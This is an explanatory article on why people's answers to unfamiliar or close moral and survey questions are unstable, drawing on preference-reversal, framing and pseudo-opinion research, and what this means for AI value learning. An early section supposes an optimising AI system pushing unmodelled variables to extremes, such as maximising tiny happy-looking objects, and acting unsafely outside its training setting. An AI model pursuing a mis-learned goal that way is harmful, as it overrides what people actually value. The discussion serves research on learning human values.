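# Instability of human judgments about unfamiliar and far-fetched cases

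## Edge-case questions and what makes an answer unstable

People sometimes have to judge a case unlike any they have met, such as whether a hospital should give its one spare kidney to this stranger or that one, or whether a perfect machine-made copy of a person would be that person. Psychologists, survey researchers and philosophers have run many experiments on such questions. In many of them, the answers change with the wording, the earlier questions, the response options, or from one week to the next. This is a problem for anyone who uses the answers as evidence, including philosophers who test theories against imagined cases and engineers who attempt *value learning*. Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want from their answers, choices or ratings, instead of having someone write it in by hand.

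### Why a learning system would ask about odd cases

The usual illustration is an old story about tanks, retold in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Researchers train a neural network, a program that learns a rule from labelled examples, to detect enemy tanks hiding in a forest. It seems to work, but all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network has only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

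This probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that contradict each other on the decade, the army and the weather (in some the tanks sit under cloud), and one man remembers hearing it in 1984 about pigeons. The story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker in the early 1960s whether the network might just have learned brightness. Nobody seems to have shown that it had. But the logical point still holds. The labelled photographs fit both the rule "there is a tank" and the rule "it is a sunny day", so they can't settle which one the researchers meant. A picture of a tank under cloud or of an empty forest in sunshine would settle it, so the system should find one and ask a person to label it.

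An *edge-case query* is a question to a person about a case on which two or more rules that fit the existing data give different verdicts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, included finding such cases in its research agenda early on. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, called this task ambiguity identification and described it as finding the dimensions along which the training data give no information, then generating queries that resemble the old examples but differ along the neglected dimension. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called it *inductive ambiguity identification* and added that the system should query the user only when necessary.

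A system can decide when to ask a person by using "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explains it with points on a plane. The learner keeps a set of candidate rules that have fit well so far, each of which gives a probability that a person would label a new case positive. If these probabilities agree to within a small margin ε, the learner gives an answer. Otherwise, it outputs a special symbol meaning "ambiguous", a person labels the case, and the learner drops the rules that now fit badly. The learner fails if it gives an answer that is off by more than ε, and it should output the special symbol only a limited number of times. Researchers have efficient methods of this kind only for simple families of rules, and the guarantees hold only if one of the candidate rules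 is correct, which is a strong assumption about human values.

The framework treats the human label as the toss of a weighted coin, where the weight is the true probability for that case. It can therefore handle a person who wavers, but not a coin whose weight changes with the phrasing of the question.

Asking about borderline cases is also not quite enough. Suppose the network already classifies pictures by brightness and now has to locate the boundary. In Arbital's example, it shows the user random fields of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and labels them all "not tanks", so the system infers that only very sunny pictures count as tanks. The system needs to ask a question that separates two different ideas of what the user meant, and surveying one boundary more and more finely may never produce such a question.

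Such questions tend to concern unusual cases, for two reasons. The first is that training data come mostly from ordinary life, so rules that fit the data agree about ordinary cases, and any disagreement between them is likely to be about unusual ones. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of a system trained on real cases of happy people, rated high, and real cases of pointless suffering, rated low. Both "happy people are good" and "human-shaped things that display happiness are good" fit these data. A cheap animatronic doll that imitates joy would distinguish the two rules, but nobody thinks to include one because the answer is too obvious.

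The other reason is that a powerful system may use its rule to search far beyond familiar cases. When a system searches for the best outcome by some measure, it will often push any variable the measure leaves out to an extreme. Soares imagines outcomes laid out along three axes: how many happy-looking human-shaped objects there are, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience sits in one small region, where the objects are about two metres tall and matter a great deal. The highest counts lie far from that region, where the objects are tiny and have no moral worth. An error about such remote outcomes would do little harm in a system that stayed near familiar ones, but an optimiser may go straight to them. This worry is still current. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among the failures of learning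 a model that does well on its training objective but acts unsafely in a different setting.

Not every ambiguity is worth a question. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. The whole proposal also assumes that the person has an answer, which is easy to overlook in the tank story because anyone who knows what a tank is can label one under cloud, and will label it the same way tomorrow. It is much less clear that people have a ready answer about artificial beings that fall somewhere between the doll and the person. If they form one only when asked, the details of the question may affect it.

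### Four kinds of instability

*Instability* here means a change in one person's answer to the same case when nothing relevant to the case has changed. It comes in four kinds, which one example can illustrate. A respondent reads about two patients, A and B, who need a kidney, and chooses A.

A *framing effect* occurs if she would have chosen B had the same facts been worded differently, for example if she had read "one transplant in ten fails" instead of "nine in ten succeed". An *order effect* comes from what she judged earlier. If the previous pair included a violent criminal, A's drinking may now look mild. A *context effect* comes from the surroundings of the question, such as a third patient on the list, or a scale from 0 to 100 instead of a plain choice. Instability *over time* occurs if she sees the same page a week later and picks B.

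These kinds of instability overlap in practice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the left and right patients and the order of the features so that participants would not recognise the repeats. A changed answer in such a study may be due to the shuffle as well as the passage of time. Experiments on wording often have a different limitation, because they give each wording to a different group. A gap between the groups is good evidence that some people would have answered differently if given the other wording, but the experimenters do not observe any one person changing their answer.

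The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant". If a doctor mentions the failure rate and not the success rate, a listener may reasonably suspect that she has a reason. So it should be checked, for each experiment, whether a change in wording leaves the case unchanged.

For a choice between two options, Boerstler and colleagues measure stability as the number of times a person gave her more frequent answer, divided by the number of times she faced the case:

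stability = max(n_A, n_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Someone who sees the pair ten times and picks A eight times has a stability of 0.8. Picking A all ten times gives a stability of 1. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, because one of the two options must get at least half the choices.

Stability scores can make answers look more consistent than they are. A person who tossed a fair coin each time would usually not split her answers exactly five and five, so her stability over ten presentations would average about 0.62. Scores in the lower quarter of the scale are therefore mostly indistinguishable from guessing. If a person's stability is 0.8, two of her ten answers drawn at random will differ about 36% of the time (16 of the 45 possible pairs), so she would repeat her first answer on a second asking less than eight times in ten. A system that asks her only once has a one-in-five chance of recording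 her minority answer, and no way to tell from its data that it has done so.

### What instability is not

People can disagree with each other while each gives stable answers. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney pairs, participants chose between a patient who would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, and one who would gain twenty years, had waited three and had none. The patients also differed somewhat in weight and working hours. The choices split almost evenly, 53% to 47%, but the average participant's stability was 86%. If all 52 participants had been tossing coins, the split would have looked much the same, but average stability would have been around 60%. So a reader can't tell from an even split in a one-time survey whether the individuals in it have settled views.

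The same pattern also appears outside ethics. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI-written responses were. They agreed poorly with one another on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But each annotator stayed largely consistent when shown a pair again after a long delay, in reversed order. A single person's judgments can also be unstable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The reader placed the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

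Vagueness is also distinct from instability, because it is a property of a concept rather than of a person's answers. There is no exact size at which a very small sandwich stops being a sandwich. A respondent may know this and consistently answer "borderline", which is a stable answer. If she has to say yes or no, she may start to waver, but part of that instability comes from the form of the question.

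Instability is hardest to distinguish from a change of mind for a reason. Someone who learns that alcoholism is partly hereditary, and then stops counting drinking against kidney patients, has a relevant reason for changing her answer. So does someone who changes her answer after thinking harder. But the stability score ignores the order of answers, so eight As followed by two Bs, which might be a considered reversal, get the same 0.8 as eight As with two Bs scattered randomly among them. *Moral Change or Noise* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a larger group of people judging kidney patients, some of whom relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. We can't tell from the choices alone whether these participants were tired, in which case an AI system should ignore their later answers, or were working out what they really cared about, in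 which case it should keep the later answers.

### The same answer and the right answer

Researchers who collect human labels distinguish *reliability*, whether a procedure yields the same answer again, from *validity*, whether the answer is right. Usage varies somewhat. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who put three things under reliability: stability within one annotator, reproducibility across annotators, and accuracy against a given standard, which is close to validity as defined here. Researchers usually check reliability by test and retest, in which the same person labels the same items again after some time.

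Consistent answers can still be wrong. The network in the tank story will give the same photograph the same label every time, and if the photograph shows an empty forest in sunshine, that label will always be wrong. People can be consistently wrong about moral questions too, and whole societies have been. Inconsistent answers also do not show that a question has no correct answer. A walker who estimates the distance to a far hill will give different figures on different days, though the hill has not moved. Her inconsistency is a reason to average her estimates or buy a map, but not to doubt that there is a distance.

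Instability limits how often somebody can be right. If a question has two possible answers and exactly one is correct, a person with a stability of 0.8 is right either 80% or 20% of the time, depending on whether her usual answer is the correct one. The stability score doesn't show which, so it isn't enough to establish that unstable answers are worthless or that stable ones can be trusted.

Judgments about a hill can be checked against an independent standard, but people disagree about what the standard would be for values. It could be a moral fact that holds whatever anybody thinks, the answer the person would give after more reflection, or whatever she prefers at the moment. On the last view, there is no further fact for an unstable answer to get wrong, so validity becomes more or less the same as reliability. On the first two, unstable answers may still be noisy readings of something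 definite.

### Far-fetched cases and close cases

Answers about a case might be unstable because the case is far-fetched or because it is close. A case is *far-fetched* if it does not occur, or could not occur, in ordinary life. A case is *close* if the considerations on each side nearly balance for the person judging it. The two properties often occur together, which makes it easy to attribute the effect of one to the other, but a case can have either without the other.

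| | Clear | Close |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Stealing a stranger's wallet | Choosing between two similar kidney patients |
| **Far-fetched** | A demon that tortures people for fun | A teleporter that copies you and leaves the original standing |

Hardly anyone would hesitate to condemn the demon, even though nobody has met one. People do hesitate over the kidney pair, which involves no fantasy. Calling that pair "familiar" is a little generous, since few respondents have ever allocated an organ, but they know about illness, waiting and having others depend on them, and hospitals do make such choices. The teleporter case is both unfamiliar and hard to judge. The machine scans a traveller, builds an exact duplicate on Mars with all her memories, and lets the original walk out of the booth on Earth. If only one of them can be her, many people feel torn about which one it is.

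Closeness is relative to the judge. A philosopher with a firm theory of personal identity may find the teleporter as clear as the wallet. Boerstler and colleagues therefore estimated it separately for each participant. They used a person's choices over many kidney pairs to work out how much weight β she gave to each feature, such as years of life gained or years on the waiting list, and then computed the gap between the two patients' total scores:

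gap = | Σ β_j (A_j − B_j) |

where A_j and B_j are the two patients' values on feature j. A gap near zero marks a close case for that person, and among the pairs that divided the participants, smaller gaps went with lower stability. All of those cases were free of demons and teleporters. An experiment that finds wavering answers about teleporters therefore leaves open whether the strangeness or the closeness is responsible, unless it also has something to say about a case in one of the neighbouring cells.

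An edge-case query can fall into any of the four categories. The tank under cloud is ambiguous for the network but clear to the person who labels it. The joyful doll is far-fetched but clear to most people. Suppose a person's earlier choices fit both "save the most years of life" and "take whoever has waited longest". The rules conflict when one patient would gain more years and another has waited longer, and the person may well be torn herself. "A person goes where her body goes" and "a person goes where her memories go" agree in every ordinary life but give different answers about the teleporter.

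## How people construct an answer at the moment of asking

Many psychologists think that when a person is asked which of two things she prefers, she often has no stored answer to report, and puts one together from whatever the question brings to mind. They call the result a *constructed preference*. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, applied the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments. Following Payne, Bettman and Johnson's account of the adaptive decision maker, he described people as having a stock of shortcuts for such cases. They start from one number and adjust it, go by the single most important feature, or ignore whatever the options have in common. The shortcut they use, and therefore their answer, depends on the task.

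Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* (2006) traces the idea to experiments in which people chose one of two things but put a higher price on the other.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The two bets below come from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payouts are almost the same:

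safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Suppose a person says she would rather play the safe bet than the long shot. Later, someone hands her a ticket for each bet in turn and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it. She asks $3.90 for the safe bet and $6 for the long shot. Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other is called a *preference reversal*. It could not happen if she had a single ranking of the two bets and reported it both times.

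In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs, and about an hour later named a selling price for each bet on its own. No real money was at stake. The students picked the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Most of the reversals came from overpricing the long shots. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payout and the safe bets only 7 cents below theirs.

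The students seem to have cared which bet they got, even though the two were worth the same on average. The researchers also asked how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The mean was 2.94, and most students never ticked "slight". Students who chose the safe bet preferred it as strongly when they went on to price the long shot higher (3.10) as when they didn't (3.06).

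In a second experiment, students gave the highest price they would pay to play each bet in 49 pairs. Reversals were less common, because people overprice long shots less when they are buying. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the bigger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the loss did not affect their prices. The ratio between the two prizes affected the prices but had almost no correlation with the choices (−0.03). The same students seem to have looked at different parts of a bet when choosing than when pricing.

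In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students played for real money, one at a time. They made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six students still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes.

The experimenter then interviewed these eleven and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after he walked them through a *money pump*. In this game, he sells the student the long shot at the price she set, swaps it for the safe bet she prefers, buys the safe bet back at the lower price she set for it, and starts again with a profit. The last two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they felt about the bets. One student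 said he valued the long shot differently when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something".

### Attempts to make it go away

Much of economics assumes that people choose whatever they rank highest, so it is in difficulty if people have no consistent ranking of two simple bets. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott therefore set out in 1979 "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts that they drew up thirteen objections, one of which was that participants may behave peculiarly around psychologists. They raised the incentives, let people say that they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for bargaining habits, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists increased the stakes or laid the money on the desk in front of the participant, and still found many reversals.

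According to Slovic, two teams (Chu and Chu, and Cox and Grether) finally eradicated preference reversals in trading experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that Cox and Grether reduced them. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared market and nonmarket settings to find out why people behave differently in them.

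So people can learn to be consistent about bets, though it is less clear what they learn. Trading may help them discover what they wanted all along, or it may teach them to stop giving answers that cost them money. Either way, someone facing a strange question for the first time has had no such training, and that will usually be true of people whom an AI system asks about edge cases.

Reversals also occur outside gambling. In a 1993 study that Slovic describes, Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of respondents reversed in this way. Unlike computers, air has no price tag, and few people have ever had to put a price on it.

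### How the form of the answer changes the weights

A reversal could arise because a person's preferences go in a circle, so that she prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Or her preferences might be consistent, but pricing distorts them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a sure sum between a person's two prices. If someone who priced the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.90 then chooses a sure $5 over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot relative to her own choice. About 10% of the reversals were circular. The rest came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, mostly from overpriced long shots.

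*Contingent weighting* is an explanation of this mismatch that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988. On this theory, a person combines the features of an option by giving each a weight, but the weights depend on the form of the answer. The following example uses invented weights and ignores the small losses. Let w be the weight on the chance of winning, and let the prize be a fraction of $16:

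score = w × chance + (1 − w) × prize

The safe bet has a chance of 0.99 and a prize of 0.25. The long shot has a chance of 0.33 and a prize of 1. If w, the weight on chance, is 0.6 when the person chooses, the safe bet scores 0.69 and the long shot 0.60, so she picks the safe bet. If w falls to 0.4 when she names a price for each bet, the safe bet scores 0.55 and the long shot 0.73, so she prices the long shot higher. This reversal involves no error, and she would repeat it if she did the same two tasks the next day.

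One suggested reason the weights change is *scale compatibility*, meaning that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so it is easy to start from the $16 prize and adjust downwards, and people don't adjust far enough. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing the cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Schkade and Johnson recorded how long people looked at each number on a screen, and found that those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

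The drop to 24% is large, but matching units can't explain the many reversals that remain. The other suggested explanation is the *prominence effect*. When people choose, they tend to favour the option that is better on the most important feature, because this is easy to do and to justify. When they have to state an exact trade-off, they give the other features more weight. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally good. Someone who wrote that the expensive programme would be worth $30 million, for example, would presumably have rejected it at an actual cost of $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

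The effect also appears in questions much like those about kidney patients. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* reports experiments in which 1,348 people, some from a broad Swedish sample and some of them experts, played the part of policy makers. They first traded health risk against cost to make pairs of treatments equally attractive to them, then chose one treatment from each pair. Indifferent people should split roughly evenly, but 92% of the choices in the general sample, and only slightly fewer among the experts (84%), went to the treatment with the lower health risk.

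Psychologists agree that the form of the answer matters, but they still disagree about how. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that ratings fell between choices and exact trade-offs, and argued that people use different strategies for qualitative and quantitative tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) collected ratings and buying prices for gambles and found that contingent weighting did not fit the data. They think the form of the answer changes how people combine the information, not just how they weight it.

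Contingent weighting predicts which way a person's answer to a novel question will shift when the form of the question changes. Suppose an AI system asks someone whether a kidney should go to the patient who would gain more years of life or the one who has waited longer. If she thinks years of life matter more, the theory predicts that she will favour the first patient more often when she picks a patient than when she says how many years of waiting would make up for one year of life. Repeating the question in the same form would not reveal this shift, because she would give the same answer each time.

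### Which considerations come to mind first

Contingent weighting takes the considerations as given, since the chance and the prize are printed on the page. For many questions, people have to think of the considerations themselves. *Query theory*, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, is about the order in which they think of them. It grew out of experiments with coffee mugs. People who have just received a mug typically want far more money to part with it than other people will give up to get one.

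On this theory, a person values a mug by asking herself questions one after another, such as "why would I want the mug?" and "why would I want the money?", and recalling reasons for each. The reasons she recalls first make it harder to recall reasons on the other side. An owner starts with the mug, so she then thinks of fewer reasons to want the money. Someone choosing between the mug and cash starts with the cash. Johnson and colleagues had people list their reasons and found that the lists predicted their valuations. They also found that reversing the order of the questions could remove the gap between owners' and choosers' valuations. This is good evidence that the order of thoughts partly causes the gap, since the mug itself hadn't changed.

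If the same process governs unfamiliar questions, then the answer about the kidney should depend on which patient's case the person considers first. A question that begins "should the hospital pass over the patient who has waited longest?" may lead her to think about fairness first and then come up with fewer reasons in favor of the extra years of life. Asking for her reasons in the other order should then shift her answer. Extending this account from mugs to artificial minds or teleporters is a further step. People know plenty of reasons for wanting a mug, but on a very strange question they may have only one or two thoughts to recall, and the first could decide their answer.

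### Sampling from a mixed store

Neither mechanism explains well why somebody would answer the same question differently a week later. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed an explanation in their 1992 model of how people answer surveys. In their model, most people have no single opinion on most political issues. They hold a store of considerations, some favouring one side and some the other, and when an interviewer asks a question, they draw on a few of these and answer according to the balance. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to people who rate the outputs of AI models. On this view, a rater samples from whatever is salient at the time, and a different sample gives a different response.

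Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question by drawing three of her considerations at random and going with the majority. If 60% of her considerations favour yes, she will say yes about 65% of the time. If she is asked again after forgetting the first interview, she will give the same answer only 54% of the time. If 90% of her considerations favour yes, she will say yes 97% of the time and repeat her answer about 95% of the time.

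This would explain why people can be sure about the torturing demon and torn about the teleporter. Almost any sample of considerations will count against the demon, while the teleporter brings up thoughts on both sides. On this model, recent events should also matter, because they change what is easy to recall. If the last question was about identical twins, the respondent may think of twins when she gets to the teleporter. When a question doesn't clearly relate to anything in her experience, she has to borrow considerations from whatever related topic comes to mind, and the wording may determine which topic that is.

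### A fixed preference with noise

A defender of stored preferences can accept that answers vary and deny that people construct them. On this view a person has a definite value for each option, and her answers scatter around it because she is tired, misreads a number or judges a little differently from one moment to the next. In a common version, the probability that she chooses A over B is

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) / s))

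where u_A and u_B are her values for the two options and s is the amount of noise. Let s be 1. For a close pair, with values that differ by 0.2, she chooses A 55% of the time. For a clear pair, with values that differ by 4, she chooses A about 98% of the time. If someone asks her twice, she will contradict herself about half the time on the close pair and 3.5% of the time on the clear one. Her preferences are the same throughout.

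This simple formula predicts that people will waver mainly on close cases, as Boerstler and colleagues found with kidney patients. It also fits an experiment by Mosteller and Nogee (1951), which Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) describe in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*. Over several weeks, people repeatedly chose whether to accept a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning an amount that varied. One participant never accepted when the prize was 7 cents or less, always accepted at 16 cents, and in between accepted more often as the prize rose.

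Random flips on close pairs are therefore poor evidence that people construct their preferences, and no evidence against it, because a person who samples from a constant mixture of considerations will produce much the same pattern as a person with fixed values and noise. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A and train an AI model on it. (In the formula, 75% corresponds to a difference in value of about 1.1 times s.) They object that the same 75% could come from someone with no opinion, or from someone responding to the order of presentation.

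Preference reversals are harder to explain as noise, because they nearly all go the same way. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this with the data from their first experiment:

| | Priced safe bet higher | Priced long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose safe bet** | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| **Chose long shot** | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Suppose that a fraction p of the responses come from a true preference for the safe bet, and that people make random errors at one rate when they choose and another when they price. If we call the four cells a, b, c and d, reading along the rows, the two error rates cancel out:

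p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no combination of true preference and error rates can produce this table.

That rules out a simple kind of noise, in which people are equally likely to err in either direction. A better version of the rival account allows the noise to be uneven. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that someone unsure of her price can make a larger error in pricing the long shot, because she can plausibly ask up to $16 for it but no more than $4 for the safe bet.

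Loomes and Pogrebna show that uneven noise can produce lopsided results even when the underlying preferences are consistent. Suppose people value a safe bet and a long shot equally, but are less sure of the long shot's value. When offered a sum slightly above that value, they take it over the safe bet 93% of the time, but still prefer the long shot to it 27% of the time. They choose between the two bets at random. About 13% of them (0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5) will therefore choose the long shot over the sum, the sum over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot, a cycle that resembles a typical preference reversal. Only about 3% will make the opposite three choices. A researcher with 100 participants could easily mistake this imbalance for a real inconsistency in preferences.

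Loomes and Pogrebna ran an experiment designed to allow for noise. They gave 184 people a safe bet (an 80% chance of £12) and a long shot (a 25% chance of £50). The participants chose between each bet and various sure sums, four times for each sum, and chose between the two bets eight times. The researchers could estimate what each bet was worth to a person from the sums at which that person switched, without asking for a price. By this measure, preferences were largely consistent. Only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. This strongly supports the noise account, since most of the apparent incoherence within a single format disappears once one allows for random variation.

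The same people also stated a value for each bet directly, four times, using a slider. To make the task as much like choosing as possible, the researchers did not mention buying or selling and always started the slider at zero. With this method, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Of the 117, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, more than the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. Someone choosing by coin toss would have a 1 in 256 chance of picking the safe bet every time.

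Noise in the prices doesn't explain it either, because the prices were too consistent. People who put a high value on one long shot also tended to put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means that the two rankings of people are identical. But the values people stated for a long shot had a correlation of only 0.165 with the values their choices implied. In a transcript of one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, a student's price for a long shot varied between 500, 650 and 550 points on three occasions, but it was always higher than the 400 points he asked for the safe bet, which he chose every time.

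A believer in fixed preferences can still explain these results by assuming that each question format biases people's answers. Tversky and Thaler described three views of value with a joke, repeated by Slovic, about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The believer can move from the second view to the first and say that people have real values but misreport them when they have to name a price. The experiments can't refute this, but it is hard to say which format distorts the answer. The long shot in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment paid £12.50 on average. People's choices implied that it was worth about £6.55 to them, while their stated values averaged £18.32. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either figure the true preference, and use choices as their baseline only because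 most formal theories start from choices.

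## Answers about things people have never considered

The bets and kidney patients in the earlier experiments involved familiar elements. If people put their answers together from whatever comes to mind, their answers should be least settled on unfamiliar topics, which bring the least to mind. Survey researchers tested an extreme case by asking people about things that did not exist.

### Opinions about a law nobody passed

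Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of this research, reports that 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter is called a *non-attitude*. Bishop called the answers about his invented act "pseudo-opinions".

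Many people will admit to having no opinion if the question offers that option. Bishop's team tested a version with the extra option "haven't thought much about this issue", and in one experiment the share with an opinion fell from 24% to 4%, as The Huffington Post recounts. The Huffington Post and the polling company YouGov later repeated the question online with "unsure" as an option, and 15% took a side. When they told another group that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39% of Republicans but only 3% of Democrats disagreed. When the question attributed the same wish to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. These people presumably based their answers about the act on real attitudes to Obama and to Congress.

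People also do this when no politician is named. The Monetary Control Act that Schuman and Presser asked about dealt with bank regulation, but many respondents seem to have taken it for a programme against inflation and supported it. In *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010), Sturgis and Smith asked people in Britain about a "Monetary Control Bill" and an "Agricultural Trade Bill". Neither bill existed, but 15% of people took a side on the first and 11% on the second. Labour supporters were more likely to favour the trade bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid to poor countries. People who said they were interested in politics were also more likely to have an opinion on it, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. Having just said they were interested, they may have felt they ought to have a view.

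Answers about things people have never considered are not simply random, though people may not think about them for long. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany for their opinion of six invented organisations. Half the participants saw a "don't know" option, and the others could only skip the question. The option cut the share with an opinion of the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name doesn't indicate what it does, from about 40% to 8%. For the "Environmental Court", whose name suggests its purpose, the share fell only from about 85% to 63%.

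The researchers also timed the answers. Quicker answers were more often pseudo-opinions, which the researchers take as evidence that respondents don't carefully work out what an unfamiliar name might mean. But the effect was small. Taking a second longer than usual lowered a person's chance of giving an opinion by about one percentage point, whereas changing the name could shift it by more than forty points. The most likely explanation is that people do use the clues in a name, but take only two or three seconds to do so.

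A question about the teleporter is more like one about the Environmental Court than one about the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, because its words bring plenty to mind. A person may therefore be answering a different question, and could still give the same answer every time. Smith points out that opinions on fictitious topics would probably be somewhat consistent over time, because the same clue would lead a person to the same guess.

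### What a "don't know" option picks up

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) argue against offering "don't know" in surveys, even though it seems an obvious way to keep people from inventing opinions. They analysed nine experiments in household surveys and found that the option attracted people who were putting little effort into their answers. Leaving it out did not make the answers worse, as measured by their consistency over time and their response to a change in the question. On this view, many people who say "don't know" have an opinion but avoid the effort of working it out.

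In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies, such as the minimum wage and the estate tax, and offered a random half of them a "don't know" option. The option changed the estimated balance of opinion on only some issues, usually by one to three percentage points. It mattered mainly on less prominent issues and for people who knew little about politics. People who had the option and still took a side were more confident in their answers. One respondent said "don't know" about the estate tax, was then asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

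Far-fetched cases are presumably closer to the estate tax than to the minimum wage, which is a reason to offer a "don't know" option. But "don't know" can mean that a person has no view or that she is torn. Smith reports that interviewers in a survey on wind energy recorded which meaning applied to each respondent, and classed 45% of the "don't knows" as torn. In the terms used earlier, those respondents faced a close case and the rest faced an unfamiliar one. Someone with no view may only need to be told what the question is about, but a single "don't know" option does not distinguish her from someone who is torn.

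### Converse's coin-tossers and Achen's reply

Nobody can have a prior opinion about an invented law, but the political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that a great many people also lack opinions on real issues. He used a survey of the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlations between their answers two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5.

Converse thought it unlikely that people had simply changed their minds. Overall opinion had barely moved, so nearly equal numbers would have had to switch in each direction. Answers given four years apart also typically correlated as strongly as answers given two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should build up over time and lower the correlation.

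Converse proposed instead that some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. On this "black-and-white" model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must have been guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. Those who stayed on one side would be a mixture of people with real opinions and people who happened to guess the same side twice. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and came close on others. It implied that up to 80% of people had no real position on a question.

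Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded that "measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". On his view, people have fairly steady attitudes, but vague questions measure them badly. Suppose each answer is a fixed attitude plus an error that is fresh every time. Then the correlation between any two interviews is

correlation = Var(attitude) / (Var(attitude) + Var(error))

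where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something is spread. If the errors have one and a half times the variance of the attitudes, the correlation is 0.4 after two years and still 0.4 after four. Steady attitudes and poor questions can therefore produce the pattern that led Converse to think people were guessing.

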